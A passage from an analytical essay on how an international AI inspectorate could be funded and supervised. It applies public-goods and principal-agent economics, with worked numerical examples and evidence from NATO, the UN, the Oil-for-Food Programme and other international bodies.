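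For the body that works from public information, Bollinger and colleagues propose limiting the share of the budget that any one funder or region may provide, because rich foundations answer to no electorate and the foundations interested in AI safety are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. They would treat company money as industry funding even when it arrives through another foundation. AI companies could still contribute computing power, access to models and staff, under written agreements that gave them no say over what the body studied or published. Bollinger and colleagues call for a mechanism to enforce all these rules, but they do not name its members in their funding plan.

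### Who would pay, and why?

Of these authors, only Curl and Bollinger and colleagues name a sum for an oversight body. Trager and colleagues write that a group of like-minded states could invest in creating their organization and that developing countries could take part at low cost, which implies that richer members would pay most of the cost. But they give the organization no budget or scale of assessments. Belfield does not say who would pay for his agency, and Ho and colleagues give no budget or funding formula for any of their four institutions.

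The same authors are more specific about money when the payers would receive something in return. Ho and colleagues would fund the collaborative with pooled money from member states and international development programmes. Their safety research project could license commercially valuable discoveries to its members at affordable prices. Belfield discusses cost-sharing at length for a separate project for the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries.

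Belfield also reports three French proposals from before the 2025 AI summit in Paris: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world organization to set binding standards. His summary gives an amount only for the fund.

An inspectorate has less to offer countries in return for their contributions. Trager and colleagues rely on trade to make countries join: participating states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and might refuse to export advanced chips to them. They suggest, as an option, requiring countries to write these restrictions into their own laws to be certified. The threat of losing its certificate and its markets should discourage a country from neglecting its national regulator, but it does much less to discourage it from neglecting its contribution to the international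 organization. Unless the founders make payment a condition of certification, a certified country that pays late can sell its products on the same terms as one that pays on time.

Countries that ask the organization to monitor their companies have a better reason to pay. They save the cost of building and updating their own agency, and the organization can withhold the service if they don't pay. But these are likely to be smaller or poorer countries, so their payments would cover only part of the budget. Charges to companies would not cover the rest. Curl estimates audit fees at $10 million a year, which would cover about 5 percent of the imagined inspectorate's costs.

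Bollinger and colleagues would seek money first from foundations, which already pay for work on AI safety and can decide faster than 20 governments. They would add government money through international channels so that no single country controlled it. The foundations have a reason to help start the body but no duty to keep funding it. If no funder could give more than 20 percent, the body would need at least five funders, and losing one could cost it $3–5 million a year. Curl argues that an AI organization should be able to carry out its core functions even without any voluntary contributions. The body Bollinger and colleagues describe could not, at least in its early years. That risk is tolerable for a small group of analysts who publish their findings, but it would be a serious defect in an inspectorate, because a developer could exploit its absence.

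The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to advanced chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import them in large numbers. Chips become outdated within a few years, so importers would need to stay in good standing. This is a strong incentive for importers, but it is less useful for raising money because some of the richest likely members are suppliers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of these chips and the equipment to make them, so the threat of losing access would have little force against them.

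Curl asks why such countries would defer to an international agency when they can set standards and control exports among themselves. Belfield answers that they would not want another country to attract developers by offering plenty of chips and few rules. Export controls can stop the chips from reaching that country, but exporters also need to know what happens inside the countries that receive them. An agency could collect that information once for all the exporters, and importers might admit its inspectors more readily than American ones. For the United States, a $46 million contribution would be worthwhile if the agency's reports contained information that its own officials and intelligence services could not get more cheaply. The United States would have less reason to pay for inspections of its own companies, because those inspections would mainly reassure everyone else.

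## Why would a state pay less than its share?

A government can want an AI oversight body, think the body's budget is too small and still have good reason not to pay more. It bears the full cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit, because inspections are a public good. If other members have already paid for most of what it wants, it can free ride on their contributions.

According to the economist Mancur Olson's general theory of groups, each member of a very large group receives so little of the benefit that nobody pays voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the theory to organizations of states, mainly NATO. These groups are small enough for some members to pay without compulsion, but Olson and Zeckhauser expected the members to pay too little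 in total, and those that valued the benefit most to pay more than their share. They defined a state's share as the same proportion of the cost as it receives of the benefit. They used this as a yardstick and did not claim that it was fair.

### An example with ten states

Suppose ten states can each give money to an inspectorate with a budget of G million dollars. Each state's benefit is 2a√G million dollars, where *a* measures how much the state values the inspectorate's work. Because of the square root, each extra million adds less benefit than the one before. Alpha has an *a* of 10, Beta has an *a* of 8, and eight small states each have an *a* of 2.

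An extra dollar in the budget G is worth a/√G dollars to a state (the slope of 2a√G). A state gains by adding money as long as this is more than one dollar, which is true until √G equals *a*, or the budget reaches a². That limit is $100 million for Alpha, $64 million for Beta and $4 million for a small state.

These limits apply to the total budget, including what other states have given. Suppose Beta starts by giving $64 million, which is its limit. Alpha adds $36 million to reach its own limit of $100 million. The budget is now $36 million above Beta's limit, so Beta cuts its payment to $28 million. Alpha makes up the difference and Beta cuts again, until Alpha pays everything. No state can then gain by changing its payment, since another dollar is worth 80 cents to Beta and 20 cents to a small state.

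| State | *a* | Budget it would buy alone | Benefit when G = 100 | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 10 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Beta | 8 | 64 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Each small state | 2 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Alpha gets 29 percent of the benefits and pays the whole bill. The budget is also far too small for the group. An extra dollar is worth (10 + 8 + 16)/√G, or 34/√G, to the ten states together, so they would do best to keep spending until √G is 34 and the budget is $1,156 million. Their combined net gain would then be $1,156 million instead of $580 million. If they divided the cost in proportion to *a*, every state would be better off than when Alpha pays alone. A small state, for example, would pay $68 million for a benefit of $136 million. But it would do better still if the others paid and it did not. (The amounts only illustrate the logic. They are not an estimate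 of what an AI inspectorate should spend.)

If Alpha leaves, Beta takes over the funding and the budget falls to $64 million. Alpha's net gain rises from $100 million to $160 million, because the inspections still make it safer and it no longer pays for them. Beta's net gain falls from $160 million to $64 million. Alpha could therefore profit from leaving if it could convince Beta that it would not return. It would have little reason to return, since restoring the budget would cost it $36 million and bring it only $40 million in benefits.

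Olson and Zeckhauser nevertheless thought that small states usually have the advantage in such bargaining. A large state loses more if it carries out a threat to stop paying, and it gains less if the threat works, because even a cooperative small ally would add little. Some threats are also hard to believe because carrying them out would be too dangerous. If the United States had cut its defence spending to nothing to make its allies pay, and the Soviet Union had then attacked, no later saving would have made up for it. A government that expects an AI catastrophe without inspections would similarly struggle to threaten to leave the inspectorate unfunded for a year. In the example, Alpha's best target for a threat is Beta, which would pay a substantial sum if Alpha left.

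Underfunding is also worse when many members each have a small interest than when one member has a large interest. If seventeen small states, each with an *a* of 2, replaced the ten states, their combined interest would still be 34 and their best budget would still be $1,156 million, but they would voluntarily provide only $4 million in total.

The example is too extreme because it ignores that a state which gets free protection is in effect richer and may spend some of its savings on more protection. Once Olson and Zeckhauser allow for this, small states may well pay something, though still less than their share. They also describe an exception in all-out war, when a country may value defence so highly that it does not cut back even if an ally does more. Britain kept up or increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Governments might react the same way for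 a while after a serious AI accident.

Small states in this model pay little because it suits their national interest, so appeals to their sense of fairness are unlikely to work. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that American lectures on the subject would only divide the alliance. They recommended changing the incentives, for instance by fixing the percentage of any extra spending that each member pays, as a scale of assessments does.

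### When the largest payer is also the one inspected

Alpha has less reason to pay if the inspectors mostly visit its own companies. Inspections take up engineers' time, may delay the release of a model and could expose trade secrets. Suppose these costs come to 12√G, or $120 million when the budget is $100 million, and Alpha's government treats its companies' losses as its own. Alpha's net benefit is then 8√G instead of 20√G, as if its *a* had fallen from 10 to 4. Alpha would now pay for a budget of at most $16 million. Beta is willing to provide $64 million, so Alpha stops paying.

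At this point Alpha is a free rider like the small states, but it still gains from every dollar that Beta spends. If inspections cost Alpha twice as much, 24√G, its *a* would be −2, and Beta's $64 million budget would leave it $32 million worse off. Alpha would then spend up to $32 million to get rid of the inspectorate, even though the other nine states together gain $320 million from it.

A free rider wants a strong body that somebody else pays for, whereas a state with a negative *a* wants a weak body even if it pays nothing towards inspections. If another government offered to cover its payment, a free rider would accept and let the budget grow, but a state that wanted a weak body would still vote against the increase. Such a state might also pay its own contribution on time, because membership lets it argue for fewer inspections, narrower rules on access or a more timid director. A list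 of arrears would then not reveal its opposition.

Not every unpaid contribution is a sign of either motive, as the American dispute with UNESCO over Palestine shows.

Indirect evidence suggests that leading AI states might want a weak inspectorate. Ho and colleagues warn that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it, and note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) finds that governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, citing American export controls on chips and China's industrial policy. It also reports that some people in the industry use talk of an arms race to ask for more public money and less regulation at home. This shows a motive for resisting inspection, but not that any government has cut an inspectorate's budget for this reason, and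 no AI inspectorate yet exists on which to test it.

Free riding and fear of inspections need different remedies. Members can counter free riding by making payment compulsory or reserving some benefits for states that pay. These measures do little about a state that fears inspections, and raising its contribution could even give it more influence over the budget. Members could instead make inspections less risky for that state by protecting trade secrets better, as Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries is meant to do. They could also inspect its rivals just as strictly, so that it gains more from the system, or prevent any single state from blocking the budget.

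### When contributions do not simply add up

In the ten-state example, a dollar from a small state does as much good as a dollar from Alpha. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is only one possibility. The three main cases are:

- **Total effort:** the result depends on the sum of what everyone contributes, as with a shared budget.
- **Weakest link:** the result depends on the smallest contribution. A city wall with one low section protects nobody.
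- **Best shot:** the result depends on the largest contribution. If one laboratory finds a vaccine, a second laboratory's weaker one adds nothing.

AI oversight could be a weakest-link good if each country inspected its own developers and a single uninspected developer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of the ten states funds its own inspections, and everyone's safety depends on the state that spends least. Alpha would like every state to spend $100 million, but a small state will spend at most $4 million, so Alpha would waste anything it spent above that. The best voluntary result is $4 million each, although about $12 million each would be best for the group.

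Some states want less safety than others are prepared to pay for. They aren't free riding in the usual sense, because a state that cuts its spending below the others' immediately lowers its own safety. Alpha can solve part of this problem with money. Raising each state's spending from $4 million to $9 million would cost each small state $5 million and bring it only $4 million in benefits, so it would need a little over $1 million in compensation. Alpha could compensate all eight, pay for its own extra inspections and still come out about $7 million ahead. It would have to make the money conditional on the inspections, or the small states would keep it and go on spending $4 million each.

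A state may also pay less because it expects others to. If every state expects the others to spend $2 million, none gains by spending $4 million alone when the result depends on the smallest contribution. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study this kind of "weakest-link" good when contributors know their own costs but not each other's. They find several stable outcomes, and even the best is inefficient. Governments would probably face the same problem, since few know what it would cost a foreign regulator to inspect a laboratory.

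A thorough evaluation of an AI model is closer to a best-shot good. If Alpha tests a model well and publishes the results, a weaker test by Beta adds little. Suppose only the best-funded evaluation counts, with the same values of *a*. Alpha might spend $100 million while everyone else waits, or Beta might spend $64 million while Alpha waits. Alpha would prefer the second outcome, which gives it a net benefit of $160 million instead of $100 million. In the shared-budget case, Alpha could add $36 million to Beta's money, but here it would have to pay for a whole evaluation itself. Both states may therefore delay in the hope that the other goes first.

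Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* tested these predictions on people who contributed in turn. As the theory suggests, free riding was lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods. Governments have more to disagree about than laboratory participants, but the experiment supports the idea that the type of good affects how willing people are to pay.

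An international inspectorate would involve all three types. Members' money adds up, and the director can send it wherever the need is greatest, so the ten-state example fits the budget fairly well. Permission to inspect works more like a weakest link, because no amount of money from other members makes up for a country that refuses entry. Model testing is closest to a best shot, and it made up about two-thirds of the imagined inspectorate's costs before overheads. Members may therefore be most tempted to wait for somebody else to cover the largest expense. But they can rely on another country's tests only if they see the results and trust them, and a government might well not trust a rival's.

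### Do small states really pay less?

Economists use the term *exploitation hypothesis* for the prediction that large members will pay more than their share. Olson and Zeckhauser tested it on 14 NATO members in 1964. They found a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the percentage of national income it spent on defence. A rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, and Olson and Zeckhauser cited its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending for purely national ends.

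They also looked at the United Nations, which is a closer parallel to an AI oversight body. For 97 members in 1961, they compared the size of each economy with the ratio of the country's total contributions to its normal assessment. The correlation was 0.40 and again significant, so larger countries did better at meeting or exceeding their assessments. This is striking because a member that did not pay risked its prestige and its membership rights. But the data cover only one year, and the ratio combines failure to pay with extra giving, so it cannot show whether small states neglected their dues or large ones were generous.

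The pattern reversed for NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, where members had negotiated each country's percentage of the cost. Smaller economies tended to spend a larger part of their national income on it (correlation −0.54). The host countries, most of them small, also kept the facilities and earned foreign currency from the construction, so the negotiated percentages may not explain the whole difference.

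Two other economists of the time, Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport, studied the Universal Postal Union, the UN, the OECD and NATO's infrastructure and saw little sign that the United States was paying too much. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that these organizations usually divide costs by fixed percentages, an arrangement under which they would expect less free riding. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory. It also means that the UN result concerns whether members pay their assigned percentages and provides little evidence about whether those percentages are right.

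Later research on NATO is less favourable to the hypothesis. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu review studies that go back to 1950. Most find the expected correlation until about 1966 and almost none afterwards. For 1999–2010, with 18 members at first and 25 after the 2004 enlargement, their own yearly correlations range from −0.02 to 0.27, and none is significant. When they compare countries with similar income per person, a weak correlation of 0.33 to 0.39 appears from 2004 to 2006 and in 2010. It disappears when they also allow for the length of the borders each country has to defend.

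They attribute this to a change in the good itself. In the 1950s and early 1960s, NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every member whether or not it paid. From 1967 it planned to answer an attack with conventional forces as well, and troops on a border protect the country that pays for them more than they protect a distant ally. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) calls this the *joint product* model, in which the same spending produces a public good and some private benefits. A state has less reason to leave the spending to others when more of the benefits are private.

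Sandler and Shimizu also found signs that free riding had returned. They estimated each member's benefit from its economy, population and exposed borders, and in some versions its risk of terrorism. Until 2002, members' shares of NATO's military spending roughly matched these benefits. After that the shares no longer matched, and the American share rose from 55.5 percent in 1999 to 70.4 percent in 2010, though some of that money served American interests outside NATO. When they combined military spending with foreign aid and payments for UN peacekeeping, they found evidence that richer members carried more than their share from 2004 onwards. Military spending is by far the largest part of this total, so the total does not show how members behaved towards the UN alone.

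Evidence from outside NATO gives little support to the exploitation hypothesis. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, Alley (2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign that members with a small share of their alliance's combined economy were free riding. The Statecraft Lab (2021) at the University of Virginia suggests this may be because an alliance's security is not a pure public good or because members bargain over who pays. In *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880–1914*, Conybeare and Sandler found that countries in these two European alliances treated their allies' military effort more as a complement to their own than as a substitute for it, whereas a free rider would have done less when its allies did more.

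DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) found that countries with alliances spend less on their armed forces when the United States also signals its support. This partly supports the idea that allies spend less when they are confident that the largest member will protect them. But rivals of those allies also spend less when American support is strong, so the allies may be spending less because they face a smaller threat.

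These results make it unsafe to assume that small states will always pay too little. Free riding seems most likely when the benefit reaches everyone and members choose their own payments. A lower risk of AI catastrophe fits the first condition well, and a body funded by voluntary contributions would meet the second. But most of the tests concern national armies, which governments pay for and command themselves. A contribution to an inspectorate pays for staff the state does not command, so a small state would get less private benefit from it than from its own army, unless the founders designed the body to provide some. The single UN estimate is the most relevant, but it is more than sixty years old.

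### Reasons to pay anyway

Private benefits can be enough to make a small state pay. Suppose one of the eight small states considers giving the inspectorate $5 million while Alpha gives $100 million. The extra inspections are worth only about $1 million to the small state. It will pay if contributing also brings something worth at least $4 million to it, such as early access to evaluations, jobs for its nationals or more prestige at the UN. If Alpha cuts its own payment in response, the small state gets no extra safety and needs the full $5 million in private benefits. A government with few AI specialists might particularly value staff posts, because its officials would return with skills that it could not easily buy.

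Rivalry can also increase funding. Olson and Zeckhauser ask how much small countries would give to the UN if they couldn't use it to pursue their national quarrels and ambitions. They conclude that an alliance whose members distrust each other may be better funded than a harmonious one, because each member has its own reasons to spend. In an AI inspectorate, two rival states might both pay generously to keep their experts involved, but they may care more about watching each other than about the quality of the inspections.

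Reserving some benefits for paying members also weakens the public good. If the inspectorate withholds a warning about a dangerous model from a country that has not paid, that country may keep using the model, and an accident there could harm members that did pay. It would be safer to reserve staff posts and detailed research for contributors but send urgent warnings to every country.

States that deal with each other every year can also agree to pay and to punish any state that stops. Suppose the ten states agree to fund the best budget of $1,156 million in proportion to *a*. A small state that skips its $68 million payment gains about $64 million that year, because the budget hardly shrinks. If the others respond by ending the agreement, Alpha goes back to paying $100 million alone, and the small state's yearly net gain falls from $68 million to $40 million. After three years, the small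 state has lost more than it gained by skipping the payment. A government that expects to be in office for longer than that, or whose officials think beyond the next election, has reason to keep paying.

This arrangement's weakness is that the punishment hurts everyone. If one small state withheld $68 million, punishing it would cut Alpha's own net gain from $340 million to $100 million a year. The small state may guess that Alpha will tolerate the missing payment instead, and it will often be right. A milder punishment, such as suspending the small state's vote, would hurt the others less and is a more credible threat.

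A small group could avoid some of these difficulties by acting without the other states. If Alpha and Beta considered only their own benefits, their best joint budget would be (10 + 8)², or $324 million, more than three times what Alpha provides alone. Beta would need a good offer to join, because it already gets $100 million of inspections for free. If Alpha paid $200 million and Beta $124 million, both would be better off. The eight small states would also gain while paying nothing, and the two large ones might reasonably decide that seeking contributions from them was not worth the effort.

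AI oversight seems well suited to a small group of states. Roberts and colleagues argue that agreement among China, the European Union and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, because so much of the capacity to develop and regulate AI is concentrated there. They also report that the three disagree about what to do, with the EU favouring new regulation, the United States a lighter approach and China a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Even the G7 members, who are much more like-minded, have disagreed over which international instruments to create.

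Three members would also notice at once if one of them did not pay. But most inspections would probably take place in the United States and China, so the states best able to overcome free riding may be the ones that most want the body to stay weak.

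## Why would states supervise the body too little?

Supervision is a public good, and even the largest member of an oversight body may gain too little from it to pay for it alone. Suppose an audit of an AI inspectorate would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of waste, and the largest member pays 22 percent of the budget. That member would spend $3 million to save itself $2.2 million, and every smaller member would lose more. No member would therefore fund the audit alone, even though the members together would gain $7 million from it.

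Auditing alone would make sense only for a member that paid more than 30 percent of the budget. If 20 members paid equal shares, each would save only $500,000, so any audit costing between $500,000 and $10 million would be worthwhile for the group but not for any one member acting alone.

The same arithmetic applies when slack reduces safety instead of wasting money. In the ten-state example, Alpha gets 29 percent of the benefits of inspections. If an audit ended careless inspections, and this was worth $10 million to the ten states together, Alpha's share would be $2.9 million, just short of the audit's cost.

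Members can avoid this problem by paying for the audit out of the common budget. The 22 percent member then contributes $660,000 to save $2.2 million, so it should vote for the audit. International organizations commonly pay for an external auditor this way. But each government pays its own officials to study the auditor's report and press for changes, so members may still free ride on each other's follow-up.

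A state may supervise the body anyway if it gets something the others do not. In the example, the largest member is $800,000 short. A minister who can tell voters that she caught international officials wasting money may value the publicity at more than that.

### When two overseers do worse than one

*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) analyses this problem mathematically. In the model, two overseers in a legislature, such as two committees, both want a government agency to carry out a project. The project costs D = θ − ξ, where θ is its inherent cost and ξ is the amount the agency's effort saves. The overseers see only D, so when the cost is high they cannot tell whether the project was difficult or the agency made little effort. The agency therefore has reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Similarly, when the director blamed one-day visits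 on late payments, her board could not tell whether that was the real reason.

Each overseer can pay C for an audit, which reveals θ with probability π. Both overseers learn the result, whoever paid. If an audit succeeds, the agency works as hard as it would for a single well-informed overseer. If the overseers don't learn θ, the agency works less hard than it would for one uninformed overseer, because each accepts less effort to avoid overpaying an agency that may be exaggerating, and ignores how this harms the other.

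Let C be the cost of an audit, X the value of a successful audit to each of the two overseers, and Z any private reward, such as publicity, for the one that carries it out. If an audit is certain to succeed, neither overseer carries it out when C is between X + Z and 2X + Z, even though its total value to them exceeds its cost. Outside that range they choose sensibly, carrying out audits that cost less than X + Z and skipping those that cost more than 2X + Z.

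In Gailmard's model, supervision can fail even when the overseers all want the same thing from the agency. He also proves that better audits can leave the overseers worse off. Suppose the truth is worth $10 million to each of two overseers, and an audit costs $2 million and succeeds 70 percent of the time. A second audit raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points, which is worth $2.1 million to the overseer who pays for it. Both therefore audit, and their combined expected gain is $14.2 million. If the success rate rises to 75 percent, a second audit adds less than 19 points and is worth only $1.9 million. One overseer then leaves the work to the other, and the combined gain falls to $13 million.

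The model leaves out some things that would help governments. Its overseers deal with each other once, whereas states on a governing board meet every year and can trade favours. Gailmard lists bargaining and repeated dealings among the possible solutions. But a board with 30 members has many more states that can wait for others to act.

### From voters to the governing board

Governments are agents of their voters, so *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2003) describes delegation to an international organization as a two-stage problem, in which voters control their government imperfectly and the government controls the organization imperfectly. In practice the chain is often longer, because a parliament instructs a ministry, which instructs the diplomat on the board.

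Voters have almost no reason to follow what the body does. The $10 million of waste costs a member with a 22 percent share $2.2 million, which is less than one cent per person in a country of 300 million. The diplomat may prefer to keep quiet, since she needs the other delegates' votes on unrelated matters and will probably move to another post before any reform takes effect.

Someone outside the board who notices a problem may be unable to do much about it. In a 2003 article on environmental reform at the World Bank, which Vaubel and colleagues cite, Nielson and Tierney hypothesized that pressure significantly changes an agent's behaviour only if it comes from the agent's immediate principal. If so, a legislator who is angry with an AI inspectorate would have to persuade her own government, which would have to persuade the other members.

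Vaubel and colleagues expect these problems to get worse as an organization grows. Each member pays a smaller share of the budget, so it saves less from better control, and it has more governments to persuade. Information is also harder to get because the organization is larger, works in more languages and has more distant members.

States may still be able to control the body. Hawkins and colleagues suggest in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006) that delegating effectively to an international body is not inherently harder than delegating to a domestic one. Domestic agencies also answer to several authorities and know more than the people who supervise them.

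### How disagreement protects the body

Disagreement among member states gives the body's staff more discretion, and the voting rule determines how much. Suppose a board has nine members, and one wants inspections to last one day, another wants two days, and so on up to nine. If five votes are enough to change the length, only five-day inspections will stand, because a majority would lengthen anything shorter and shorten anything longer. If a change needs six votes, inspectors can choose any length from four to six days without being overruled. If it needs consensus, they can choose any length from one to nine days, because at least one member will block any change.

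Vaubel and colleagues mention two other ways disagreement may help the agent. Members who fear a stalemate may give the organization more discretion at the start, and a divided membership may be unable to reform it later. But they also note that members with very different preferences may hand over fewer tasks. In their data, organizations whose members differ more in income per person do have fewer staff. A small staff can still do its work badly, so this finding is weak evidence about slack.

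Some members may prefer a badly run body. Suppose $4 million of the $10 million of waste goes to a contractor in a country that pays 5 percent of the budget. Ending the waste would save that country's government $500,000 and cost the contractor $4 million, so the government may oppose even a free audit. A state that fears inspections of its own AI developers has a similar motive, and it can object that the audit is too expensive.

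### Two cases in which members had little money at stake

From 1996 to 2003, the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil while under sanctions and spend most of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers. A sanctions committee of all fifteen Security Council members could stop a contract, and because it worked by consensus, a single member could hold one up.

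Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the UN Oil-for-Food Programme. In 2005 an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, concluded that Iraq's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments from more than 2,000 companies. Most of this money came from suppliers of civilian goods, who commonly overcharged the programme and paid part of the price back to Iraq.

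The committee did check whether Iraq might use the goods it was buying for weapons, and the United States and Britain held up billions of dollars' worth of goods for that reason. UN staff warned the committee about suspiciously high prices, but members did not hold up contracts because of them. Governments also knew that Iraq was selling oil to Jordan and Turkey outside the programme, and largely tolerated it because both countries were American partners that the sanctions had hurt.

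Free riding explains part of this. Iraqi oil paid for the goods and for the UN's administrative costs, so no member would have saved a dollar by stopping an inflated contract. The United States and Britain did care about Iraqi weapons and worked hard on that issue. Iraq also favoured companies from countries it considered friendly, including Russia and France, whose governments therefore had little reason to look closely at the prices. The secretariat was also at fault, and the inquiry criticized its management and weak internal auditing.

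The UN Office for Project Services manages construction and purchasing for governments and other UN organizations. Its income comes from the fees it charges them. Over the years it built up large reserves from these fees, and its managers invested some of the money in housing and energy projects. Roughly $60 million went to a group of connected companies. The office later had to set aside tens of millions of dollars for likely losses on the projects. In 2021 UN auditors reported problems with the investments, but the head of the office resigned only in May 2022, after press reports.

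A board of 36 states governs the office, along with the UN's development programme and population fund. These states pay the office no assessed contributions, so its surpluses did not look like their money and its losses did not raise their bills. The office's clients had paid for particular projects, but being a client did not give them a seat on the board. After the scandal, the board commissioned outside reviews and decided that the office should return excess reserves to those who had paid the fees.

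These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often members neglect supervision. They do suggest that funding an AI inspectorate with audit fees or other outside income could weaken supervision, because each member's share of the cost of any waste could fall from a few percent to nothing.

### Does supervision get worse as membership grows?

Vaubel and colleagues tested whether growing membership weakens supervision of international organizations. They reasoned that, if it does, staff should grow faster than membership. They collected staff numbers for 27 organizations between 1950 and 2001. In the 24 they analysed, staff grew by 3.2 percent a year and membership by 2.5 percent. Across 817 yearly observations, a 10 percent increase in members was associated with about 14 percent more staff (an elasticity of 1.36).

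This result is fragile. Staff and membership both rose over the period, and two rising series can move together without one causing the other. The elasticity fell to 1.02 when Vaubel and colleagues allowed for a time trend, and to 0.82 when they allowed for staff numbers in earlier years. The lower figure would mean that staff grew more slowly than membership.

Staff numbers are also a poor measure of slack. The IAEA's staff grew from 661 in 1964 to 2,136 in 2000, while its membership rose from 82 to 130. That is one of the fastest staff increases relative to membership in the data. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required many more states to accept the agency's inspections. Vaubel and colleagues adjusted for changing tasks in eight organizations, but not the IAEA. An AI body that started by writing reports and later began inspections would look wasteful by the same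 measure.

They also expected a member that paid a larger share of the budget to supervise more and keep staff numbers down. At first they found that a larger share for the biggest payer went with more staff. They suggest this is because the United States became stricter under President Reagan, while its share was falling. When they combined the American share with whether a Republican was president, the expected effect appeared, but it became statistically insignificant once they controlled for each year separately. Average staff growth fell from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards, which they attribute mostly to American pressure. A large payer can therefore impose discipline, but whether it does seems to depend on its domestic politics as well as its share of the budget.

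Studies of national governments test divided supervision more directly. Clinton and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 American federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus about who influenced their policies. When more congressional committees oversaw an agency, its executives reported that Congress had less influence compared with the president. The survey covers 2007–2009, when Congress and the president belonged to different parties.

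*Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* comes closer to an experiment. It uses data on almost half a million Indian villages, where political and administrative boundaries do not align, so some local officials answer to one politician and others to several. A public employment programme worked about 10 percent better where officials answered to only one. The gap was smaller where politicians could claim credit for improvements, as one would expect if overseers are more willing to do work that benefits others when they also gain from it. Politicians seeking villagers' votes have a stronger motive to supervise than diplomats on a governing board, so the gap could well be larger in an international body.

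Heldt and colleagues compared the internal rules of sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations that led to slack. Both included staffing rules that favour the organization over its members. In one, the organization also had wide access to outside parties, and in the other it had extensive authority and a vague mandate. An AI inspectorate would need some of these features, because its director must be free to hire specialists without governments choosing them, and its inspectors must talk to companies and independent researchers.

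### Members who interfere too much

Governments can also damage a body by trying to control it for national ends. Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* that this is the main obstacle to good performance, ahead of misconduct by officials. States create an organization to pursue a shared interest, but as circumstances change, each state is tempted to use it for its own purposes. Officials, by contrast, often want the organization to succeed, because good results attract money and influence and because many of them believe in its aims.

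Lall compared 53 organizations using ratings of results, cost-effectiveness and responsiveness from five donor governments: Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. He also surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations about how decisions were made in practice. His measure of autonomy covers whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, whether a single state can veto decisions, and how much money comes from sources other than states.

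Organizations with more autonomy in practice had better ratings in five of his six statistical models. Autonomy on paper had no significant relationship with the ratings in any of them, and it was only loosely correlated with autonomy in practice (0.35). A founding treaty that protects an AI inspectorate from interference may therefore not be enough.

The direction of causation is uncertain, because the data describe the organizations at roughly one point in time. States may leave an organization alone because it already works well. More than three-quarters of the 53 organizations work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, where a mistake seldom threatens a powerful state's security. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that tighter control always improves performance.

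Lall's findings also seem to conflict with those of Heldt and colleagues. Lall finds that close alliances with outside partners strengthen an organization's autonomy, which he thinks is good for performance. Heldt and colleagues find that access to outside parties, together with favourable staffing rules, leads to slack. Both could be right, because Lall relies on ratings of how well organizations performed, while Heldt and colleagues look for signs that member states reacted to conduct they did not want. An inspectorate that refused to drop an embarrassing case might perform well and still provoke such a reaction.

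Lall's measure of autonomy does not include whether anyone audits the organization, so a body could score highly and still publish its accounts, answer questions and submit to outside evaluation. His results are an argument against national vetoes and political pressure, but they do not show whether members should check an organization's work more thoroughly.

Dismissing a bad director is among the most useful things members can do, but they can use the same power to punish an independent one, and it can be difficult to tell which they are doing. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and stockpiles, voted to dismiss its director, José Bustani, before his term ended. The United States led the campaign and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons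 treaty, which could have complicated American plans for war. An international administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

### Why an AI body would be harder to supervise

Many member states of an AI inspectorate would have few specialists able to check its work. In Lall's data, organizations with more technically complex work had more autonomy in practice. He measured complexity by whether staff do their own research and how many senior managers have a graduate qualification in the field. He argues that states find it hard to propose policies they do not understand, or to see how a policy will affect them.

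Lall regards this as an advantage because it keeps national interests out. The same difficulty could also hide poor work in an AI inspectorate. The United States and China have the experts to follow the inspectors closely. However, they also have many companies to protect, so they might complain about strict inspections but not lenient ones.

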